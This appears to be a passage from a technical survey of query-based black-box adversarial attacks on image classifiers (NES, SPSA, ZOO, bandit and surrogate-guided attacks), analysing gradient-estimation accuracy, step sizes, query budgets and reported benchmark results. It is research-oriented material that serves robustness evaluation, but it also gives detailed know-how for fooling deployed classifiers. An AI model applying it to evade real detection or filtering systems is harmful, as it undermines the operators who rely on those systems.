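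Each input value now takes a random walk with a slight bias in the right direction. After 100 steps with 50.5% of signs right, the values have moved an average of 1.1 steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 10 steps. About 54% of them have moved the right way, whereas a single estimate from 5,000 directions gets 55% of the signs right. Taking signs at every step discards the sizes of the estimated slopes, which reduces accuracy as much as using about a third fewer directions.

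The partial-sign experiment in *Prior Convictions* set a fifth of the signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip. The random signs cancel on average, so on a linear loss the single step of 0.05 gains as much as a step of 0.01 with every sign correct. Real attacks in the same paper succeeded with less movement in the right direction. The $\ell_\infty$ version of NES used 100 queries for each step of 0.01, and its successful attacks took about 17 steps on average. Over those steps, the average input value moves about 0.002 in the right direction, which is half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

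However, the experiment's success rate of more than 60% counts every sampled image that the classifier got wrong after the step, including some it would have got wrong anyway. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment, their ImageNet classifier labelled only 792 of 1,000 images correctly before any attack. A step with no correct information would therefore still show an error rate of about 21%, plus any errors caused by random noise of size 0.05. Counting only images that the model first got right, they found that the correct signs for the largest 30% of slopes produced about 70% errors on all three datasets. The limits were generous, at 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under $\ell_2$ limits, the same steps did much worse on two of the datasets.

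The models were also undefended. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's own attack, SignHunter, flips blocks of signs and keeps the flips that raise the loss. It fooled a standard MNIST model on every image, using 12 queries on average. With the same limit of 0.3, a model trained on adversarial examples kept 91.47% accuracy against up to 5,000 queries per image. The finding that very rough signs suffice should not be assumed to apply to such a model.

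### What happens at the boundary

Once the search reaches the edge of the neighbourhood, projection starts to erase its progress. In an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $R$, the attacker scales the whole change back to length $R$ after every step that leaves the ball. This shrinks the accumulated forward part along with the drift, so older steps gradually fade. On a linear loss with steps of length $\alpha$, the forward part $f$ settles where the new progress balances the shrinkage:

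$$c\,(R^2-f^2)=\tfrac{\alpha}{2}f .$$

With the $\ell_2$ settings above, $f/R$ is about 0.14, and further queries can't improve it. Halving the step size nearly doubles $f/R$, but the search needs about four times as many steps to get there.

Clipping has the same effect in the cube. With a limit of 0.05 and steps of 0.01, each input value can occupy only 11 positions. If 50.5% of the signs are right, the average value settles 4.4% of the way to the correct corner, and it nearly reaches that level after about 75 steps. Steps of 0.002 raise the level to about 18% but require roughly 20 times as many steps. An attack that stalls at the boundary may therefore be using steps that are too large for its noise, and the stall is easy to mistake for robustness in the model.

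The gradient also changes direction as the image moves. Ilyas and colleagues computed true gradients along the paths of NES attacks on 1,000 images and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps. This figure alone does not show whether progress accumulates over 100 steps, because the similarity would fall to about 0.35 after ten steps if the gradient turned independently by that much each time. But the gradients remained correlated even with steps of length 4, close to the whole allowance, which suggests that much of the gradient is shared across the neighbourhood.

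### Curvature, step size and momentum

Near a maximum the loss curves downwards, and sideways movement is no longer free. Take a perfectly round maximum at distance $r$. A step of length $\alpha$ changes the squared distance by $-2\alpha c r+\alpha^2$ on average, so the search stops approaching when

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{2c} .$$

For $c=0.014$, that is about 36 step lengths from the top. An attacker following the exact gradient would end up within half a step of it. An attacker using noisy estimates has to shorten the steps or sample more directions to get closer.

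Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found the same limit on a toy problem, minimising the squared distance to a random point in up to 100,000 dimensions with a fixed step of 0.01. SignHunter initially progressed faster than NES when there were many dimensions and few steps, but then it began to oscillate. Its updates are always $+1$ or $-1$ in every coordinate, so its steps cannot shrink as it nears the minimum.

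Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, worked out how long a step can be before the noise takes over, for steps proportional to the estimate. They studied minimisation, but the results apply equally to maxima with the sign of the loss reversed. With exact gradients, the limit on the multiplier $\eta$ is $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in any direction. With a single random direction per step, the limit lies between

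$$\frac{2}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)+2\lambda_{\max}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2}{\mathrm{Tr}(H)} .$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all the coordinate axes. It appears because a random direction generally has a component along every curved direction. The limit is 12 times lower than with exact gradients if the loss curves equally in ten directions and is flat in the others, and 268,205 times lower if it curves equally in all 268,203. Averaging $n$ directions raises the limit by nearly a factor of $n$ in the second case.

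Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous update to each new estimate, so each estimate eventually moves the point by $\eta/(1-\beta)$ times its value. With exact gradients, momentum damps oscillations, and at $\beta=0.9$ it raises the largest stable value of $\eta/(1-\beta)$ to 19 times the limit without momentum. Song and colleagues show that this benefit disappears with random directions, because momentum accumulates the random errors along with the signal. The limit on $\eta$ falls to about $2(1-\beta)/\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, so the limit on $\eta/(1-\beta)$ is about the same as without momentum.

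The running average has a different effect on an attack that takes signs or rescales its steps. With $\beta=0.9$, the average behaves like an estimate from 19 times as many directions, and its cosine similarity to the gradient rises from 0.014 to about 0.06. But successive averages share most of their errors, so the parts of the steps perpendicular to the gradient no longer cancel as well. On a linear loss, the overall path is no better aligned with the gradient than before, though it goes further in the same number of steps. The extra distance helps when queries are scarce but does harm near a maximum.

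Song and colleagues tested their theory by training small image networks, with the weights as the variables. The trace settled close to the predicted limit. When they increased the step size partway through, the loss jumped and the search moved to a region with a smaller trace. It is less clear whether attacks behave this way, since they usually take fixed-length steps and run for hundreds of iterations rather than many thousands.

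### Different seeds, different end points

The seed of the random number generator determines which directions the attack samples, and so which way it drifts. After 100 steps on a linear loss, two attacks on the same image that differ only in their seed have both moved 1.4 forward and 10 sideways, but in unrelated sideways directions. The cosine similarity between their total changes is only about 0.02. Their gains are still almost identical, because with 50 directions per step, forward progress varies by about 10% from one step to the next, but total progress over 100 steps varies by only 1%.

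On a linear loss, then, runs with different seeds end at very different points but reach almost the same loss. This no longer holds when the loss is curved or has separate maxima. One run may reach a region where following the gradient crosses the decision boundary, while another gets stuck at a lower local maximum. Near the boundary, a tiny difference in loss can also decide whether an attack counts as a success. How much success varies across repeated runs therefore has to be measured.

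*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) offers some evidence from fine-tuning a language model. Averaging the outputs of two models trained with different seeds improved accuracy, which usually means that the models make different mistakes. Averaging two models trained with the same seed but different clipping thresholds, which cap each measured slope before the update, gave no such gain as long as clipping was strong in both. Compared with no clipping, clipping led to solutions with higher accuracy but also higher loss.

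Clipping the slopes should matter less in an attack on one input and one model. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the average clipped update is a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual training examples, with relatively less weight on large gradients. An attack of this kind has only one gradient in the sum, so clipping shortens the average step but keeps its direction.

### When noise helps

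Some of the noise may work in the attacker's favour. As the previous section showed, random sampling follows the averaged loss $F_\sigma$, which smooths out ripples much narrower than the sampling radius. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, examined what this does to the choice among equally good solutions. A Taylor expansion gives

$$F_\sigma(x)=L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2L(x)\right)+\dots$$

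When the search minimises, the extra term penalises sharp valleys. When an attacker maximises instead, the same term favours broad peaks over narrow ones, because the trace of the Hessian is negative at a peak. An adversarial example on a broad peak would probably be more robust to rounding and other small disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the search approaches the flattest minima of a smooth convex function, meaning one whose only valleys are global minima. The guarantee requires on the order of $d^4/\epsilon^2$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is here the permitted error in the trace. Neural network losses are not convex, and no attack can run $d^4$ steps. The preference for flatness is also weak at the usual sampling radius. With $\sigma=0.001$, the traces at two peaks have to differ by 20,000 to offset a difference of 0.01 in the loss. Ordinary gradient descent also reduced the trace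 in the same paper's language-model experiments, in most cases to a smaller value than random sampling did, so flatness is not peculiar to random sampling.

Song and colleagues found a stronger effect from long steps, with which a search cannot settle where the trace is large. The distance $\alpha/(2c)$ suggests a similar effect for attacks with fixed-length steps. A search that hovers 36 steps from the top of a round peak cannot stay on a peak narrower than that. It will leave a small, poor maximum where exact gradient ascent would get stuck, but it will also miss a narrow peak that holds the only adversarial examples.

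Noise also helps at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. Exact gradient ascent can stall there, but a random sideways step almost surely has some component in a rising direction. Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that zeroth-order methods escape saddle points. Leaving a true local maximum is harder because the search must first drift to a lower loss.

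### Convergence rates and the cost of dimension

Theory gives the number of queries, up to constants, that guarantees an accuracy of $\delta$. For a concave loss, which has a single peak, $\delta$ is the remaining gap to the maximum. For a general smooth loss, $\delta$ is the length of the gradient at the final point, because finding the global maximum is usually infeasible.

| Problem | With gradients | With loss values only |
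|---|---|---|
| Concave, exact values | $1/\delta$ | $d/\delta$ |
| General smooth loss, exact values | $1/\delta^2$ | $d/\delta^2$ |
| General smooth loss, noisy values | $1/\delta^4$ | $d/\delta^4$ |

Losing access to gradients multiplies the number of queries by $d$ in each row. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case for general smooth losses by learning the useful directions once and reusing them. This holds even for randomised methods that choose each query using all the earlier answers. Their proof constructs a loss with a long series of stages, each hiding a new direction that the search must find before it can continue. *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* (2026) treats searches that stay within a ball, which is closer to an attack.

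Sign-based bounds can be even worse. *Sign-OPT* (2019), an attack that sees only labels, has a bound of order $\sqrt{d/T}+d/\sqrt Q$ on the average gradient length, where $T$ is the number of steps and $Q$ is the number of directions per step. More steps reduce only the first term. Ignoring constants, the second term falls below 1 only when $Q$ exceeds $d^2$, which is about 72 billion for Inception-v3.

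Real losses are much easier to search than these worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point to several proofs that replace $d$ with a quantity based on the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss curves in only a few directions, most of the drift does no harm and the search can take longer steps. In an attack, though, the size of the neighbourhood still limits the steps, however flat the loss is.

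The guarantees also concern how many steps the search needs to get close to a point where the gradient vanishes, whereas the attack ends as soon as the label changes. On Inception-v3, the successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks took 17 steps on average, far too few for a bound proportional to $d/T$ to guarantee anything.

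## Dividing a query budget between samples and steps

With mirrored pairs, a budget of $Q$ queries allows $Q/(2n)$ steps of $n$ directions each, so the attacker must choose between many rough steps and fewer, more accurate ones.

On a linear loss, the choice makes no difference to the overall direction of the attack. Noisy steps accumulate, as the previous section showed, and combining the cosine formula for one estimate with the one for a whole path of $T$ steps gives

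$$c_T=\sqrt{\frac{nT}{nT+d+1}}=\sqrt{\frac{Q/2}{Q/2+d+1}} .$$

Only the total number of directions matters. For Inception-v3, with 10,000 queries and steps of length 1:

| Directions per step | Steps | Forward | Sideways | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.43 | 3.2 | 0.135 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.135 |

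The distances differ only because every step has the same length. An attacker who quadruples $n$ and doubles the step length $\alpha$ moves as far forward and as far sideways as before, for the same number of queries. As the previous section showed, the level at which a search stalls at the edge of an $\ell_2$ ball and the distance at which it stalls from a round peak both depend on $\alpha/c$, and $c$ grows with $\sqrt n$. So as long as $n$ is far below $d$, sample size and step length act as a single setting, $\alpha/\sqrt n$. Raising it speeds up early progress but worsens the final result.

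This equivalence fails for long steps because the true gradient changes direction along the way. The neighbourhood also limits step length. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, raising $n$ from 50 directions to 1,250 would require steps of 0.05, long enough to reach from the centre of the cube to a face in one step.

Large samples also delay the first change to the image, which comes only after 16,384 queries in an attack with 8,192 directions per step. But a graphics processor can evaluate many test points at once, and Uesato and colleagues give this as one reason for averaging over many directions.

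### The case for one direction per step

Lin, Song and Xu (2025), in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, solve the allocation problem for searches whose steps are proportional to the estimate. They study minimisation without a neighbourhood. Let $K$ again limit how fast the gradient can change. A step of $\eta\hat g$ then improves the loss, on average, by at least

$$\eta\|g\|^2-\frac{K}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 .$$

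The mean squared length of the estimate is $\|g\|^2(n+d+1)/n$, so the best multiplier is $\eta=n/(K(n+d+1))$, and the guaranteed improvement is

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{2K}\cdot\frac{n}{n+d+1} .$$

Sampling more directions improves each step, but less than proportionally. The gain per direction is proportional to $1/(n+d+1)$, which is largest at $n=1$. Lin and colleagues prove that sampling one direction per step gives the best guarantee for convex and general smooth losses, and for convex losses measured with random noise.

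For image-sized inputs, the difference is tiny. On Inception-v3, using 50 directions per step instead of one reduces the guaranteed progress by 0.02%, and using 8,192 reduces it by 3%. On CIFAR-10, using 50 reduces it by 1.6%, and halving it takes 3,072.

The result also depends on how one counts queries. Lin and colleagues count one query per direction, but a one-sided estimate also needs a query at the current point, for a total of $n+1$ per step. Progress per query is then proportional to $n/((n+1)(n+d+1))$, and the best sample size becomes $\sqrt{d+1}$, about 518 directions for Inception-v3 and 55 for CIFAR-10. Using one direction per step would waste nearly half the budget. With mirrored pairs, both queries measure the slope, so $n=1$ is still best by a tiny margin.

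Lin and colleagues tested the rule on four standard problems with 1,000 variables, under fixed budgets of 500 and 20,000 queries. In every case, one direction per step gave the best result, and each increase in $n$ made it worse. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, using 20,000 queries and 1, 10 or 100 directions per step. They tuned the step size separately for each setting, and one direction again gave the best result.

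The formula cannot explain that last result if $d$ is the number of weights, because the penalty for 100 directions would be less than one part in a million. A more likely explanation is that the loss curves in relatively few directions. If it curves equally in $r$ directions and is flat in the rest, $r$ replaces $d$ in the formula. With $r=10$, a search with 50 directions per step makes only a fifth as much progress per direction as a search with one. But the one-direction search needs very long steps to get that advantage, and an attacker who must stay inside a small neighbourhood usually can't take them.

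The least-squares estimate, by contrast, has a guaranteed gain per step proportional to $n/d$, so for convex and general smooth losses every split of the budget gives the same guarantee. On strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the estimate does best with $d$ directions per step, enough to recover the exact gradient. For an attack on Inception-v3, 10,000 queries are too few for even one such step.

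### Larger samples on ImageNet

Uesato and colleagues varied the sample size in attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with 75% accuracy. They attacked 100 random test images, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 and taking at most 300 steps. Their "batch size" is the number of finite differences in each gradient estimate. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack.

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
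|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The original table's caption labels these figures success rates, but they are accuracies, so a low number means a strong attack. SPSA and NES gave almost the same results. ZOO did far worse, but Uesato and colleagues ran it without the importance sampling and reduced search space that its inventors used on ImageNet.

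The larger batches also had larger query budgets. According to the paper's pseudocode, each finite difference takes two evaluations, so the limit rose from about 154,000 queries per image at a batch size of 256 to 4.9 million at 8,192. The fall from 29% to 0% therefore reflects both better estimates and 32 times as many queries.

A second comparison held the budget fixed by giving smaller batches more steps. Attacks with large batches took longer to find their first adversarial examples but eventually succeeded more reliably. This would be expected if the step length stayed the same. Cutting the batch size by a factor of 32 would then raise $\alpha/\sqrt n$ as much as making the steps 5.7 times longer, which speeds up early progress but worsens the final result. Uesato and colleagues do not mention retuning the step length for each batch size, so small batches with shorter steps might have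 done just as well.

For their main experiments they chose a batch size of 8,192, because they cared more about reliable attacks than about saving queries. Many of these attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, though ten steps at that size used 164,000 queries. Attacks were much easier on CIFAR-10. On 1,000 images, every method brought a model with 94.5% accuracy down to 0% within 32,768 evaluations, and SPSA had it below 5% after 2,048.

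### How a cap changes the figures

Ilyas and colleagues allowed their targeted NES attack up to a million queries per image. It succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. (The median is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, which slightly favours the reading that each step took 50 queries.) With a cap of 11,550, the same attack would have succeeded on only about half the images, and its median would have been lower because the slower successes would have become failures.

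The median also depends on the settings. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) reports a similar attack under the same cap, with the least likely class as the target. Two-sided NES succeeded on every image, with medians of 14,815, 17,723 and 20,222 queries for sampling radii of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. One-sided SPSA, which gets nearly twice as many directions from the same number of queries, needed about a quarter fewer queries than the best two-sided attack when its radius was 0.0001, but it succeeded less than one time in ten at a radius of 0.01.

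Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, limited NES to 4,000 queries per image. On a standard MNIST model, the targeted attack succeeded on 77.5% of images and averaged 2,544 queries per image. Since each failure used the full 4,000, the successful attacks must have averaged about 2,120. Dividing all the queries by the number of adversarial examples gives 3,284, which Suya and colleagues use as their main measure of query use. The same run could therefore be reported as 2,120, 2,544 or 3,284 queries. *GRAPE* (2026), which compares attacks under fixed budgets of 2,000 and 4,000 queries, counts each failure at the full budget, as in the 2,544 average.

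Even a stated query cap can be wrong. For ImageNet, Suya and colleagues give a cap of 10,000 queries, which they attribute to the NES paper, but they also report that NES succeeded on every image with an average of 18,797 queries. The average cannot exceed the cap, and the cap in the NES paper was one million.

Plotting the average number of queries against the success rate, as *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) does, makes results less dependent on the cap. Comparing success rates across papers is still risky. Mahmood and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back in Black* that such comparisons are valid only when the attacks had matching constraints.

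*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing whether a cap is too low by doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack still improves. When Suya and colleagues raised AutoZOOM's limit from 2,000 to 4,000 queries, they found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST, so the original limit was too low. But an attack with estimated gradients can also fail to improve because noise has stalled the search at the boundary, so the tester also has to try more directions per step or shorter steps.

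### Measured accuracy and total queries

Few papers report how closely their estimates match the true gradient. *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does so for an attack that trains a neural network to predict gradients. The network learns from the gradients of other classifiers and then adapts to the target. On tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, it adapts every third step by measuring 500 coordinates of the gradient with two-sided differences, which takes 1,000 queries. In the steps between, it predicts the gradient without queries.

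| Attack on ResNet-34 | Method | Cosine with true gradient | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Meta attack | 0.356 | 3,268 |
| Untargeted | ZOO | 0.395 | 25,344 |
| Targeted | Meta attack | 0.225 | 12,897 |
| Targeted | ZOO | 0.363 | 88,966 |

The numbers in the last column also appear in the paper's main results, where they are average query counts for whole attacks rather than single estimates. Dividing the cosine by them therefore does not give the accuracy gained per query.

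Random directions are a better baseline. A tiny-ImageNet picture has 12,288 input values, and on a linear loss NES would need about 1,780 mirrored directions, or 3,570 queries, to produce a single estimate with a cosine of 0.356. The meta attack used fewer queries than that for an entire untargeted attack, so what it had learned about gradients saved many queries.

However, a higher cosine did not always mean a higher success rate. In the targeted attacks on ResNet-34, AutoZOOM used a single random direction per step and succeeded on 95% of images, with an average of 52,174 queries, while the meta attack succeeded on 54% and ZOO on 60%.

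### Changing the sample size during the search

A high $\alpha/\sqrt n$ helps early in a search but harms it later, so an adaptive schedule starts with few directions or long steps, then adds directions or shortens the steps.

AutoZOOM increases the number of directions once, when it first fools the model and starts shrinking the change to the image. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that using more than one direction in this second phase made the final change smaller, but that the benefit levelled off at four. By the argument above, halving the step length should help about as much as going from one direction to four.

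*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a more gradual schedule. The attack receives only labels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. At step $t$ it samples $B_0\sqrt t$ directions, where $B_0$ is the initial number, and takes a step of $1/\sqrt t$ times the remaining distance to the original. If $B_0$ is 100, the attack uses 500 directions at step 25 and 1,000 at step 100, for a total of about 67,000 over the first 100 steps. Relative to the remaining distance, $\alpha/\sqrt n$ falls as $t^{-3/4}$, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ if only the steps shrank.

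*PopSkipJump* (2021) cites the convergence results in the HopSkipJump paper as the justification for such choices. But the theorem on step size assumes exact gradients and steps that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$ relative to the remaining distance, so it supports shortening the steps but doesn't justify this particular growth in the number of directions.

Attackers can also reuse old samples. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) uses momentum to reduce the noise without extra queries, but sets it to about 0.5 instead of the usual 0.9. With sign steps, 0.9 kept the search moving in the same direction. A setting of 0.5 averages over the equivalent of three estimates, compared with 19 at 0.9.

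All these schedules treat every query as equally informative and as using the same amount of the budget. If the model's answers vary randomly, the attacker may also have to use part of the budget to repeat queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers attacks in which some queries use more of the budget than others.

An attacker with many images can also divide the budget among them. Suya and colleagues looked for 10 adversarial examples among 100 ImageNet images and saved more than 70% of the queries by attacking the most promising images first. This order doesn't save queries for a developer measuring robust accuracy, who has to attack every correctly classified image. But attacks on easy images rarely use their full share of the budget, so the developer can use the remaining queries on images where the attack has not yet succeeded.

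## Choosing better directions to sample

Random directions are close to the best choice only for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient. Real attackers usually know something about it from their estimates at earlier steps, from the fact that the input is an image, and possibly from a similar model they own.

Cheng and colleagues work out what one good guess is worth. Let $p$ be a vector of length 1 that may point roughly along the gradient, and let $D$ be the square of its true cosine similarity with it. The attacker measures the slope along $p$ and along $n$ random directions perpendicular to $p$ and to each other, then projects the gradient onto the space they span. The expected squared cosine similarity of the result is

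$$D+\frac{n}{d-1}(1-D),$$

compared with $n/d$ for random directions alone. On Inception-v3, a guess with a cosine of 0.1 has $D=0.01$, as much as about 2,700 random directions provide. Adding it to 50 random directions raises the cosine of the estimate from 0.014 to 0.1. If the guess is useless, $D$ is zero and the attacker has wasted one measurement per step. The guess beats one more random direction as soon as its cosine exceeds $1/\sqrt d$, which is only 0.0019 here.

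### Past steps

The easiest guess to obtain is the previous estimate, which takes no preparation. True gradients at successive steps of NES attacks had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as an earlier section described, so an estimate that was good at one step is still fairly good at the next.

But the attacker carries over an estimate, not the true gradient. Suppose each step uses 50 new directions and the gradient turns in ways unrelated to the estimate's errors. At each step, the old estimate keeps 81% of its squared cosine with the gradient, and the new directions add $n/d$. The estimate then settles at a cosine of about 0.03, a little over twice what 50 directions give on their own. The gradient turns less with shorter steps, and if successive gradients had a cosine of 0.99, the estimate would settle at about 0.1.

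In a related result, Cheng and colleagues prove that, for smooth convex losses, the convergence rate stays the same over a fairly wide range of step lengths. Steps shorter than the ideal length slow the movement, but the expected squared cosine can then settle at a higher value, which makes up for the lost speed.

### Neighbouring pixels

Ilyas and colleagues measured how similar gradient values are at neighbouring pixels. They took the gradients for 5,000 ImageNet images, divided each into square tiles and replaced every value with the average for its tile and colour. The averaged gradients kept a relatively high cosine similarity with the originals, even when the tiles were large. Their attack uses tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, so it estimates about 7,500 numbers instead of 268,203.

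The cosine formula shows what such a reduction can gain. Suppose the attacker samples only within a space of $d'$ dimensions, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the true gradient and its projection into that space. (For tiles, the projection is the blurred gradient.) On a linear loss, the estimate from $n$ directions then has a cosine of about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d'+1}} .$$

Cutting $d$ by a factor of 100, to 2,682, raises the square root for 50 directions from 0.014 to 0.135. The estimate would be ten times as accurate if the reduced space contained the whole gradient. But a randomly chosen space with 1% of the dimensions contains only about 1% of the gradient's squared length, so $s$ is about 0.1, which cancels the gain. Reducing the dimension this much therefore helps only if the chosen space contains more than 1% of the gradient's squared length.

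The space can contain more of the gradient than its size would suggest and still miss most of it. With $s=0.3$, 91% of the gradient's squared length lies outside the space. Fifty directions then give a cosine of 0.04, three times better than an unrestricted search, but no number of directions can raise it above 0.3. Beyond about 24,000 directions, the unrestricted search is more accurate. Cheng and colleagues likewise object that restricted searches in general may be unable to reach the optimum. If fine-grained changes would fool a model but coarse ones don't, an attack confined to tiles will make the model look robust, and more queries won't correct the mistake.

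### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues combine both kinds of knowledge in an attack that keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. They borrow the method from bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action each round and learns only that action's loss. Here the action is the guess $v$, and its loss is the negative of its inner product with the true gradient. The attacker can measure this loss with finite differences.

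Each round tests whether tilting the guess one way or the other along a random direction $u$ would improve it. In a simplified version for the $\ell_2$ ball:

```
bandit_attack(L, x):
    v ← 0
    repeat until the label changes:
        u ← random vector, average squared length 1
        s ← [L(x + σ(v + δu)) − L(x + σ(v − δu))] / (2σδ)    (two queries)
        v ← v + η·s·u
        x ← project(x + α·v/‖v‖)
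```

$\delta$ sets the size of the tilt, and $\eta$ sets how strongly each measurement corrects the guess. The paper's pseudocode reverses the sign of the correction, which would lower the loss. For the $\ell_\infty$ cube, a multiplicative update keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. To add the tiling, the attacker keeps $v$ and $u$ on the coarse grid and enlarges them before changing the image.

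Each correction is very noisy, but the running guess $v$ accumulates thousands of them. On a linear loss this resembles momentum, which does not make the path's overall direction more accurate. The running guess probably helps more at the edge of the neighbourhood, where projection removes earlier progress from the image but leaves $v$ unchanged.

The following results are for Inception-v3 in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, with at most 10,000 queries per image:

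| Attack | Failures | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, past steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, past steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The last column gives the fairest comparison of speed. In the $\ell_2$ setting, using past steps alone helped much less, reducing failures from 34.4% for NES to 30.4%. Adding tiles reduced them to 15.5%. Ilyas and colleagues did not report results for tiles without the running guess, so the effect of tiling alone is unknown.

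They chose the settings on Inception-v3 and used them unchanged on two other classifiers. On VGG16 in the $\ell_2$ setting, the full bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images and NES on only 11.6%, although the paper describes the bandit attack as consistently better. When the bandit attack succeeded, it took about half as many queries as NES, averaging 594 compared with 1,244. This combination of more failures and faster successes would be expected if the tiles suited some images and excluded the solution for others, but poorly matched settings could also produce it.

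### A smaller space, learned or fixed

AutoZOOM also searches a reduced space, which Tu and colleagues built in two ways. In the first, the attacker samples a small pattern and enlarges it by bilinear resizing, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values. The second uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them. The attacker samples changes to the code, and the network's second half, the decoder, turns them into changes to the image. Training the autoencoder requires unlabelled images and computing time, but no queries to the target.

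On ImageNet, the reduced space had 1.15% as many dimensions as the image. Both versions succeeded in every targeted attack on 50 images. The autoencoder version needed an average of 13,525 queries to find its first adversarial example, only 5% fewer than the 14,229 needed with plain resizing. On CIFAR-10, with one setting of the attack's objective, it needed 58% fewer queries (259 instead of 624). Tu and colleagues nevertheless recommend resizing for robustness tests because it needs no training.

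They also ran the attack without any reduction, and on ImageNet it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reduced space saved about 35–40% of the queries. The CIFAR-10 space had one-sixteenth as many dimensions as the image, so it could have saved up to 94%. On a linear loss, the queries needed are proportional to $d'/s^2$, so a saving of 38% would mean the CIFAR-10 space held only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length. The estimate is rough, because the decoder is nonlinear and the attack did not use plain gradient steps.

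### Directions from a surrogate model

An attacker who owns a similar model can compute its gradient exactly and use it as the guess. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* introduced an attack called P-RGF that mixes the surrogate's gradient $p$ into every random direction:

$$u=\sqrt{\lambda}\,p+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to $p$. The best weight $\lambda$ depends on the cosine similarity between $p$ and the target's gradient. The attacker estimates this from the measured slope along $p$ and from the slopes along some extra random directions, which reveal the length of the gradient. If $p$ points the wrong way, the measured slope is negative and the attacker reverses it.

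The formula for $\lambda$ relies heavily on the surrogate even when the cosine is small. For an Inception-v3 image and 50 directions, $\lambda$ is 0 if the cosine is below 0.0019 and reaches 1 at 0.019. Above that, P-RGF skips the random directions and uses only the surrogate.

This is the best choice for a single estimate but may be a poor one for a whole attack, because a surrogate's errors tend to repeat, while errors from random directions cancel over many steps. If the loss is linear and the surrogate's gradient is constant, with a cosine of 0.02 to the true gradient, the overall cosine is still 0.02 after 100 steps. With 50 random directions per step, it reaches 0.14 after 100 steps.

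*Diversity Can Be Transferred*, by Tashiro, Song and Ermon, takes many directions from the surrogate instead of one. Its method, output diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores. The direction to test is the gradient of that sum with respect to the image, scaled to length 1. Each direction takes one backward pass through the surrogate and no queries.

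The chain rule suggests why this works. The gradient of the target's loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of its class scores. With 1,000 classes, it lies in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, while the images in these experiments have 150,528 values. If the surrogate's scores respond to the image similarly to the target's, ODS samples directions from roughly the same space without needing the weights.

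Tashiro and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a cap of 10,000 queries. RGF is a one-sided random-direction estimator. Each table cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Setting | RGF, no surrogate | P-RGF | RGF with ODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, untargeted | 100%, 633 | 100%, 211 | 100%, 133 |
| $\ell_2$, targeted | 99.3%, 3,141 | 97.0%, 2,296 | 99.3%, 1,043 |
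| $\ell_\infty$, untargeted | 97.0%, 520 | 99.7%, 88 | 100%, 74 |
| $\ell_\infty$, targeted | 25.0%, 2,971 | 65.3%, 2,123 | 92.0%, 985 |

ODS helps most in targeted attacks. In the targeted $\ell_2$ attack, P-RGF saved queries but succeeded slightly less often than the attack with no surrogate. Attacks that use a surrogate don't always need fewer queries, though. In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Square Attack, which tries square-shaped changes without a surrogate, needed 60 queries on average, while ODS with four surrogates needed 78.

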